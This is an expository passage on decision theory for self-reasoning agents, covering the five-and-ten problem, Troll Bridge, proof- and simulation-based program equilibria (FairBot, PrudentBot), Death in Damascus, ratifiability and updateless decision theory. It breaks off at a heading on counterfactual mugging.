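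People also make absurd predictions about actions they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the \$10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the \$5. This does her no harm, because she still takes the better bill. The formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better bill, and it keeps the agent from taking that bill.

### Three repairs

If an agent is uncertain of its own actions because its hardware might fail, its conditional probabilities are well defined, but that doesn't make them sensible. Suppose an agent can go left for \$5 or right for \$10 and always plans to go left. Once in a million trips, a cosmic ray damages its circuits and sends it right, and the damaged agent then crashes at a cost of \$100. The agent goes right only on these trips, so it expects going right to cost \$100. If that is why it plans to go left, it has made the same mistake as before. The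 problem also remains if the agent is unsure what situation it is in, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof about that case.

Another repair, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent occasionally take each action at random. An agent that faces many five-and-ten problems and explores in 1% of them will learn that the \$10 bill is worth \$10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

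Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off, so stealing as exploration can look profitable. But if the agent stole whenever it had the chance, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

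A third repair, the *chicken rule*, makes the agent immediately take any action that it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent had a spurious proof that taking the \$10 yields nothing. Combined with the easy proof that taking the \$10 yields \$10, this would prove that the agent doesn't take the \$10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. So if Peano Arithmetic is sound, the spurious proof can't exist.

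The probabilistic form of the chicken rule makes the agent take any action to which it gives probability zero. Extending the rule to any action with a probability below some small threshold makes it almost the same as epsilon-exploration, except that the agent's overconfidence, rather than outside randomness, triggers the unusual action.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, due to Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule itself causes the agent to choose badly. The agent gets 0 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

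In the original version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that acts only on proofs refuses to cross, which is understandable, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. One would expect an agent that weighs probabilities to do better, because it should cross if it thinks an inconsistency is very unlikely.

Demski's probabilistic agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing. Let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

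1. Suppose $Q$ is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of $Q$. If it gave crossing any positive probability, it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and so would stay.
3. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if $Q$ is provable, $Q$ is true. The agent's logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it also proves $Q$.
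5. The agent is now certain that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stays.

If the agent had crossed because crossing looked better, the troll would have left the bridge alone. But the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it would give up the 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit. The argument works without logical omniscience, as long as the agent respects the proofs it can see and eventually sees this one.

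Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts it as a dumb reason. The agent then reasons that if crossing is provably bad, it would cross only when exploring or when it assigned probability zero to crossing, and both lead to an explosion. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then find the Löbian argument and stop.

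A reader replied that the reasoning seems sane when restated: an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski agreed that this makes the case against the proof-based agent less clear. But this defence doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which never needed a proof that the bridge was safe.

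Demski's own objection is that an agent shouldn't judge an action by assuming that only a fool would take it. In his example, a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she rejects the winning move. An onlooker who saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to conclude that its reasoning had failed, but the agent shouldn't use that conclusion to decide whether to cross. An agent that does so makes the same kind of error as an evidential reasoner who avoids a harmless food because eating it would be a sign of disease.

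The problem is specific to agents that reason logically about themselves. An ordinary trial-and-error learner can also fail to cross if the troll punishes it for exploring, but it will cross if it starts out optimistic enough. The logical agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion, whatever it believed at first. Without the chicken rule, such agents are prone to spurious proofs, a much more common problem than Troll Bridge, but with it they fail at Troll Bridge. A full account of what would happen if an agent took an action it doesn't take might resolve this dilemma, but nobody has one. Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, so that any agent will be open to this kind of argument.

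Both problems show a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to choose the larger sum. They are not forecasts of how real machines will fail. Demski and Garrabrant write that they discuss agents that know their own actions "not […] because we worry" that intelligent machines will have trouble inferring what they will do. The agent does not start with a division between itself and the rest of the world. Whoever sets the problem does, and can work out what happens when different agents are placed in that world, so the confusion is easy to miss from outside.

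### Cooperation by proof

The theorem that costs an agent \$5 here can also help two agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code. Each gets \$3 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets \$4 and the other gets nothing.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the copy-matching program are an equilibrium, because it defects against any other program. But if one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same program in another language, both programs defect.

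A more flexible program would predict what its opponent does. Simulating the opponent leads to the same endless loop as with Match and Differ, so Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

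When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to commit itself first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Vladimir Slepnev had shown in unpublished work that they cooperate. Let $A$ be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs, Peano Arithmetic can prove

$$\Box A \to B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box B \to A.$$

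If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then $A$ and $B$ are each provable, so both are true by these two formulas. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $A \land B$, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates and defects only if it doesn't. If two programs instead defected on finding a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would prove that both defect. Similarly, the first five-and-ten agent takes the \$5 because that is what it does when it finds a proof.

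The two FairBots can have different code. They can be written in different languages, and they can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided both systems include a common system in which the argument above works.

FairBot's main weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets \$3 when it could have had \$4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues reject the reply that this is only fair. They suggest that a person with a cold is in a sort of prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which could mutate into something much nastier but almost certainly won't. Nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

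Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

The second test needs a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could not cooperate even with itself.

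Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs some test of this kind. If a program acts only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour towards itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The program can't distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

No program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think nobody should expect to meet such a program in practice, but they found no formal definition of a best program that excludes it. They also don't claim to have shown that rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their programs rely on a perfectly reliable exchange of source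 code, which people's ability to read each other resembles only slightly at most, and possibly on intractably long computations.

### Proofs of limited length

As defined so far, FairBot isn't strictly a program, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied FairBot$_k$, which looks only for proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. He reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of FairBot$_k$ do against each other when $k$ is very large. All of them either said that neither program finds a proof and both defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

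In fact both cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem in which $\Box_n$ means "provable in at most $n$ characters". If a system proves

$$\text{for all } k,\ \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k),$$

then there is some number $\hat{k}$ for which it also proves $p(k)$ for all $k > \hat{k}$. For FairBot$_k$, $p(k)$ is the sentence "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself", and $f(k)$ is $k$.

The theorem requires the limit $f(k)$ to grow faster than the lengths of the proofs the argument uses. These proofs are short because the argument is the same for every $k$, so applying it to one value mostly adds the symbols needed to write $k$ down. If $k$ is $10^{100}$, writing it takes 333 binary digits, while the search allows $10^{100}$ characters. Encoding proofs as numbers makes them longer, but Critch expects the encoded length to grow only in proportion to the original length if the proof system is well designed.

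He extends the result to any two agents that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation, if each searches longer when its opponent's code is longer. The two agents can differ in design and in their limits, as long as both limits are high enough. This makes FairBot an actual program, but an impractical one, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The theorem also doesn't give a value for $\hat{k}$.

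Critch argues that FairBot challenges causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so a causal theorist would say that either FairBot could do better by printing "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A program that printed "defect" would not be FairBot, and its opponent, having read its code, would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

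### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about an opponent such as a large neural network are hard to find, but one can still run the network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating anything. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

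Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, with a simulation in place of the previous round. A program that always defects gets \$4 when Oesterheld's cooperates by chance and \$1 otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it averages \$1.15, compared with \$3 for cooperating. Defecting is more profitable only if $\varepsilon$ is above two thirds.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs based on proof and on simulation can cooperate with each other, using FairBot and the simulator as examples. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, because it either cooperates by chance or copies FairBot. So the simulator cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem, it is provable. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulator if PrudentBot's second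 test accepts opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability instead of always. This change is needed because the simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance.

Like FairBot, the simulator has the weakness of cooperating with CooperateBot, a topic of the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). It also fails with more than two players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so at an $\varepsilon$ of 5% each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and their number can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this to a hydra. In the published version, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) describe programs that reach a much wider range of equilibria, but prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs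 can.

MIRI's work moved from proofs to reflective oracles and logical inductors. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that this partly overcame the Löbian obstacle to self-trust but lost the cooperation that Löb's theorem had made possible. One proposed replacement for FairBot, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. This is not an equilibrium, because if NicerBot adds one percentage point, an opponent can defect 1% of the time and still receive full cooperation.

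### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach to the agent's own choices. In each round $t$, their agent chooses one option and estimates the reward it will get, then receives a reward from 0 to 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't choose, so the agent doesn't need to know what they would have brought.

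A hypothesis in this theory is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. Roughly, a boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if it fails these tests badly enough.

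To make the second condition exact, let $M$ be the set of rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis, and let $r_t$ be the reward in round $t$. The hypothesis's record up to round $T$ is

$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t).$$

If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, this record must fall without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money until it can no longer win. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(t\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $t$. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't distort the agent's estimates in the long run. But each hypothesis's total allowance grows without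 limit over time, so it can always save up for another test. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem where the \$5 bill gives a reward of 0.5 and the \$10 bill gives 1, one hypothesis always recommends the \$10 and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be 1 in every round. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires almost always taking the \$10. A spurious proof could still lead some hypothesis to predict 0.5 for the \$5, but the agent has no reason to follow it.

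Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general. If an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option and a reward that it guarantees, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of those guarantees. This covers a repeated Troll Bridge in which the troll acts only if Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Assuming Peano Arithmetic is consistent, crossing is always safe, and the agent learns to cross. The Löbian argument can at most produce a hypothesis that recommends staying and promises a lower reward.

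The guarantee doesn't cover a troll that also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses only to test a hypothesis. Every test would fail, so crossing could never build up a good record. This is closer to the trial-and-error learner's situation than to the logical agent's, because the agent would be avoiding something that really had hurt it each time. The security-guard case also remains open, because honesty has no guaranteed reward when the interviewer bases hiring on a prediction of the agent's behavior.

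The theory also handles a choice that is contradictory for a logically omniscient agent. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the option it wasn't going to take. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because the other option gives 0 whenever the agent tries it. This would be a failure under many theories of learning, because in each round the other option seems to have been worth 1. An agent could meet their standard by randomizing, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't require this, partly because minimizing this kind of regret can mean accepting lower rewards.

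When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. Some other standard learning methods always lead to defection. The criterion doesn't ensure cooperation, though, because it allows nearly any pattern of play in which each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself. By contrast, two FairBots with long enough searches are certain to cooperate. The criterion's guarantees, like a logical inductor's, apply only in the long run.

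## Choices that are evidence against themselves

Oesterheld and colleagues described an option that gives a reward only if the agent's program chooses the other one. The agent has a reason to switch whichever option it expects to take. Philosophers have studied such choices since 1978, mostly as a difficulty for causal decision theory.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from an old story that Gibbard and Harper (1978) turned into a decision problem. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment was always in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. He will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. Choosing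 either city is therefore strong evidence that Death will be there.

In the version of causal decision theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to David Lewis, the agent lists the possible states $K_i$ of everything his act can't influence, and rates an act $A$ by

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, V(A \,\&\, K_i),$$

where $V$ is the value of the outcome. Here the states are the two possible entries in the book. Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time for either city, survival is worth 1 and death 0. Let $a$ be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says "Aleppo" is then $0.99a + 0.01(1 - a)$, or $0.01 + 0.98a$. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book says "Damascus", and staying saves him if it says "Aleppo", so

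$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 0.99 - 0.98a, \qquad U(\text{Damascus}) = 0.01 + 0.98a.$$

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| 0.3 | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.892 |

The more he leans towards a city, the worse it looks. The two values are equal only when $a$ is one half.

Now suppose that having to buy a camel and ride to Aleppo lowers the value of going there by 0.1, a tenth of the value of surviving, to $0.89 - 0.98a$. The balance point moves to $0.88/1.96$, or about 0.449, where both cities are worth 0.45. This makes him less likely to flee, but he would still waver even if the reduction were half the value of surviving.

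Evidential decision theory gives a stable answer. The man has a 1% chance of surviving wherever he goes, so he should stay and save the price of the camel. A page on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Death in Damascus*, describes the evidential agent as choosing where it would be more comfortable to spend its last days.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey, who had developed a leading form of evidential decision theory, wanted it to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he added the requirement that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to someone who has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this exact. Let $U(B \mid A)$ be the causal value of $B$, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she will do $A$. Then $A$ is ratifiable if

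$$U(A \mid A) \ge U(B \mid A) \quad \text{for every available act } B.$$

If Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who has decided to take one box expects \$990,000 from it but would expect \$991,000 from taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to take both expects \$11,000 and would expect only \$10,000 from taking one, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

The requirement doesn't settle the Damascus case, because neither choice is ratifiable. Once the man has decided on either city, he gives himself a 1% chance of surviving there and a 99% chance of surviving in the other. In other cases, the requirement allows too much. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" that rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, because an agent who is sure of taking one expects nothing from the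 other.

Skyrms also shows that an agent with enough self-knowledge must be certain in advance that her act will be ratifiable. This holds if she knows that she will get some new information (perhaps just by thinking), update on it, and then take the act with the highest causal value, and if she also knows what she would do for each possible result. In Newcomb's problem, she must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. But Skyrms's "mean demon" punishes the agent for doing what it predicted, with a loss of 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. Neither act is ratifiable, so no starting probabilities fit what she is supposed to know about herself. Skyrms remarks that such self-knowledge "flirts with paradox". Like the liar sentence, her hypothesis about herself has no fixed point if it must specify a definite act.

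### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms's remedy, in a book also published in 1990, was to allow intermediate credences. When an act looks better, the deliberating man raises his credence in it only a little, revises his credence about the appointment book to match, and calculates again. Suppose he changes $a$ each time by a quarter of the difference between the two acts' expected values. Starting from 0.1, he moves to 0.296, then 0.396, then 0.447, roughly halving his distance from one half at each step. If the camel costs 0.1, he settles at 0.449 under the same rule. For the mean demon, the balance point is a credence of two thirds in the first act, where both acts have an expected loss of about 33.

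Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, builds a decision theory on this process. His principle, taken from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", is that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. On his theory, a rational person's credences about her own acts are in equilibrium, meaning that her rule for revising them leaves them unchanged. If there are several equilibria, she is in the one with the highest expected value, which for the nice demon means the second act. Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if there are finitely many acts and states and the rule for revising credences is continuous. The continuity condition excludes a predictor that pays people only if they are not certain what they will do. Arntzenius argues that no physical system could implement such a predictor if, as seems plausible, the laws of nature are continuous.

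The theory also explains some of game theory. If all players start with the same credences, treat each other's acts as independent, and know each other's rules for revising credences, the equilibria of their deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game.

However, an equilibrium doesn't determine which city the man should go to. Arntzenius's "mixed decision" is a set of credences, not a plan to toss a coin. If the man tossed a coin that Death couldn't foresee, he would survive half the time, but if he only has a credence of one half in each city, he is still 99% confident that he will die. Arntzenius points out that people rarely have a suitable randomizing device, and that having one would give them a different set of options. He concedes that the result is "odd, to say the least", because his theory evaluates credences about acts but never the acts themselves.

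With a side bet, this gap costs the man money. Suppose he must choose a city and, at the same time, decide whether to pay \$1 for a ticket that pays \$10 if he survives. At the balance point, the causal calculation gives each city a 50% chance of being safe, so the ticket has an expected profit of \$4, and he buys it whichever city he chooses. If he were offered the ticket separately, he would use his 1% credence of surviving, expect to lose 90 cents, and refuse.

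### The psychopath button

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) describes a case in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Many people think pressing it would be plainly wrong. Egan agrees, on the general principle that it is irrational to choose an option you confidently expect to cause a worse outcome than the alternative.

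In Arntzenius's numerical version of the case, pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul initially gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath. That would rise to 90% if he learned that he will press and fall to zero if he learned that he won't. At first, the causal value of pressing is $0.01 \times (-100) + 0.99 \times 10 = 8.9$, so he should press. Once he decides to press, the value becomes $0.9 \times (-100) + 0.1 \times 10 = -89$. (The published paper mistakenly prints −80.) If he then decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10 again, so neither choice is ratifiable.

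If he deliberates gradually, he stops when pressing is worth 0. This happens when his credence that he is a psychopath is $1/11$, which requires a credence of $10/99$, or about 10%, that he will press.

James Joyce reaches the same equilibrium but draws a conclusion about acts. He argues that Paul should not act on his first calculation, because he can learn more, without losing anything, by considering what he is now inclined to do. Once Paul reaches equilibrium, pressing and not pressing are equally good, and he may pick either. In a talk, Joyce (2009) distinguishes two principles about regret. The strong principle forbids any act that the agent knows he will regret choosing. The weak principle forbids such an act only if there is an alternative he would not regret. In Paul's case, the strong principle forbids both options and the weak one forbids neither.

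This answers the charge that causal decision theory tells Paul to press. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly holds that the theory should leave Paul undecided about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath. But Egan's intuition was that Paul must *not* press, and none of these accounts implies that. Joyce's is the hardest to accept, because it permits Paul to press even though he will think pressing 90% likely to kill him as soon as he settles on it. However, Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal often depends on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

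Evidential decision theory implies that Paul shouldn't press the button, but Egan doesn't recommend the theory, because it also implies that people should avoid harmless acts that are merely symptoms of a disease. He says he wishes he had another theory to offer. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Ahmed argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, the button case doesn't either. He is partly right, since in both cases the causal theorist ignores what an act would reveal about a fact it can't change. But Paul, unlike a two-boxer, regrets his choice as soon as he makes it. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends the causal theory. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon suggests that aversion to risk may account for part of the intuition against pressing. Even at the first step, a cautious person might refuse to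 take a 1% chance of losing 100 in order to gain 10.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

All these remedies give the agent credences about the act it is still choosing. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that no adequate theory of decision should contain such probabilities, explicitly or implicitly. Isaac Levi agreed, and his position became known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

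One of their arguments is that if a credence is a willingness to bet at certain odds, a bet on one's own act can't measure it, because the bet changes the reasons for acting. Suppose going for a walk is worth \$2 more to Ana than staying in. She would refuse to pay \$9 for a ticket that pays \$10 if she stays in, since the profit is too small. But she would pay \$900 for one that pays \$910, although the odds are worse, and then stay in to collect the money. Her bets depend on the profit, so they don't measure how likely she thought she was to stay in.

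They also argued that such credences are useless, since the agent is choosing between the acts rather than guessing which will happen. Levi added that a person who is certain she won't do something no longer has it as an option. If she is certain that she will choose rationally, and knows which acts are irrational, those acts were never options, so the requirement to choose rationally doesn't exclude any of the options she has.

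Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) concluded from these arguments that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek (2016) went further and argued that self-prediction belongs in deliberation. The argument about bets is weak if betting is only a fallible way to measure credence, as most philosophers now think. Offering someone a large bet on whether she will be cheerful tomorrow may cheer her up, but she can still have an opinion beforehand. Joyce's reply explains why a prediction need not take away the agent's freedom. While deliberating, she can treat her beliefs about her act as self-fulfilling. She doesn't have to accept that she will do what her past behaviour suggests, because a decision to do otherwise would be good evidence that she will do otherwise.

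The Damascus case also offers a reply to the charge of uselessness. To apply causal decision theory, the man needs a credence about which city is written in the appointment book. If he gives "Aleppo" a probability of 0.3, and accepts that the book is right 99% of the time whichever city he chooses, then the laws of probability fix his credence in going to Aleppo at $0.29/0.98$, or about 0.296. He can avoid having a credence about his own choice only if he has no definite opinion about the book's entry or its reliability.

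An embedded agent has even more trouble avoiding beliefs about its own choices. Its world-model describes the machine it runs on, so anything the model implies about that machine bears on what the agent will do. A logical inductor assigns a probability to "this program goes to Aleppo" as it does to any other sentence. Levi's warning about certainty still applies, because if the agent is certain it won't take an act, probabilities conditional on that act are 0/0, which is undefined. Gradual deliberation avoids this by keeping every act's probability above zero until the agent acts. But when the deliberation ends in a tie, a deterministic agent breaks the tie in some definite way, and a predictor with its source code can foresee how. For Match and Differ, the equilibrium probabilities were actual chances because the oracle answered randomly. Without a similar source of randomness, a credence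 of one half only measures the agent's ignorance of what it will do.

Some philosophers have defended evidential decision theory with a milder version of the same idea, in which an agent notices its own inclination, or "tickle", before acting. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that evidential theory recommends two-boxing after all, because once the agent knows its inclination, the act provides no further evidence about the prediction. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) discusses a recent version by Simon Huttegger, in which deliberation reconciles evidential and causal decision theory. Skyrms's nice demon example suggests that any such agreement will be limited. If prediction is perfect, the evidential values of the two acts stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation, but the causal value of whichever act the agent rejects ends at 0.

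### Dependency equilibria

Spohn later distinguished an ordinary model of a decision, in which the agent's own acts have no probabilities, from a *reflexive* model. In a reflexive model, the agent also represents its own beliefs and desires as causes of its acts. In Newcomb's problem, these beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and Spohn argued in 2012 that even a causal decision theorist should therefore take one box.

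He had already applied a related idea to games. A *dependency equilibrium* is a probability distribution $p$ over all the players' acts together, in which each player's act may be informative about the others'. For two players, where $u(x, y)$ is the first player's payoff if she does $x$ and the other does $y$, any act $x$ she might take must satisfy

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(x, y) \;\ge\; \sum_y p(y \mid x')\, u(x', y) \quad \text{for every alternative } x',$$

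and likewise for the second player. Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* has the same formula except that $p(y \mid x)$ appears on both sides. Aumann's player asks whether she would gain by switching while the other's expected behaviour stayed the same, which is the test of ratifiability. Spohn's player takes into account what switching would show about the other player. If an alternative has probability zero, $p(y \mid x')$ is undefined, so Spohn approaches $p$ through a sequence of distributions that give every combination of acts some probability, and compares the limits.

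In the prisoner's dilemma that the FairBots played, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is, and so is mutual cooperation. Suppose mutual defection has a small probability $\varepsilon$ and each combination with a lone defector has the much smaller probability $\varepsilon^2$. A player who defects should then expect the other to have defected too, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the expected value of defecting approaches 1 and that of cooperating approaches 3. There are also equilibria in between. For example, if both cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and each lone-defector combination has probability 1/6, a player can expect 2 from either act.

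If Death and the man play a game in which Death wants to meet him and travel is free, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to choose either city with probability one half. But any distribution in which they always end up in the same city is a dependency equilibrium. Such a distribution fits a Death who predicts well, and the man can't improve his prospects by going elsewhere. If the camel costs anything, he stays in Damascus in every such equilibrium, as he would under the evidential theory.

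A game can have many dependency equilibria, so the players still need a reason to expect the particular correlation that one of them describes. Exact copies of a program have such a reason, and so do two FairBots that have read each other's code. Two strangers who meet once don't, even though mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

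## Updateless decision theory and reflective consistency

The man in Damascus wavers because his choice is evidence of where Death will be. An agent can also come to disagree with its earlier self by learning something true. Ana, for example, planned to stay in on Thursday, but once the editor had paid her, she no longer had a reason to. Updateless decision theory is a proposal for ending such disagreements by having the agent choose the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, and keep to it.

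### Alice's card

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the disagreement with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low. She may show it to Bob, who is in the next room and can't see her face. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is High, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whatever the card is. Bob pays a Brier penalty, so he states his true belief. They play only once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks.

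If Alice draws a Low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so showing it looks best. But Bob knows that she would reason this way. If she had drawn High and hidden it, he would have concluded that it was High and said 1, and she would have lost \$1. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, Bob learns nothing and says one half, so she always loses 25 cents.

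No policy does better than hiding every card. If Bob is accurate, his forecasts $p$ average one half whatever Alice does, so her expected loss is $\tfrac14 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. Any policy that moves his forecast away from one half increases the variance and therefore her expected loss.

Before drawing, Alice would pay up to 25 cents to bind herself to hide the card. Once she sees a Low card, she would pay up to 25 cents to be released. She judges the odds correctly both times, but before the draw she counts her losses with either card, and afterwards only those with the card she has.

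### Counterfactual mugging

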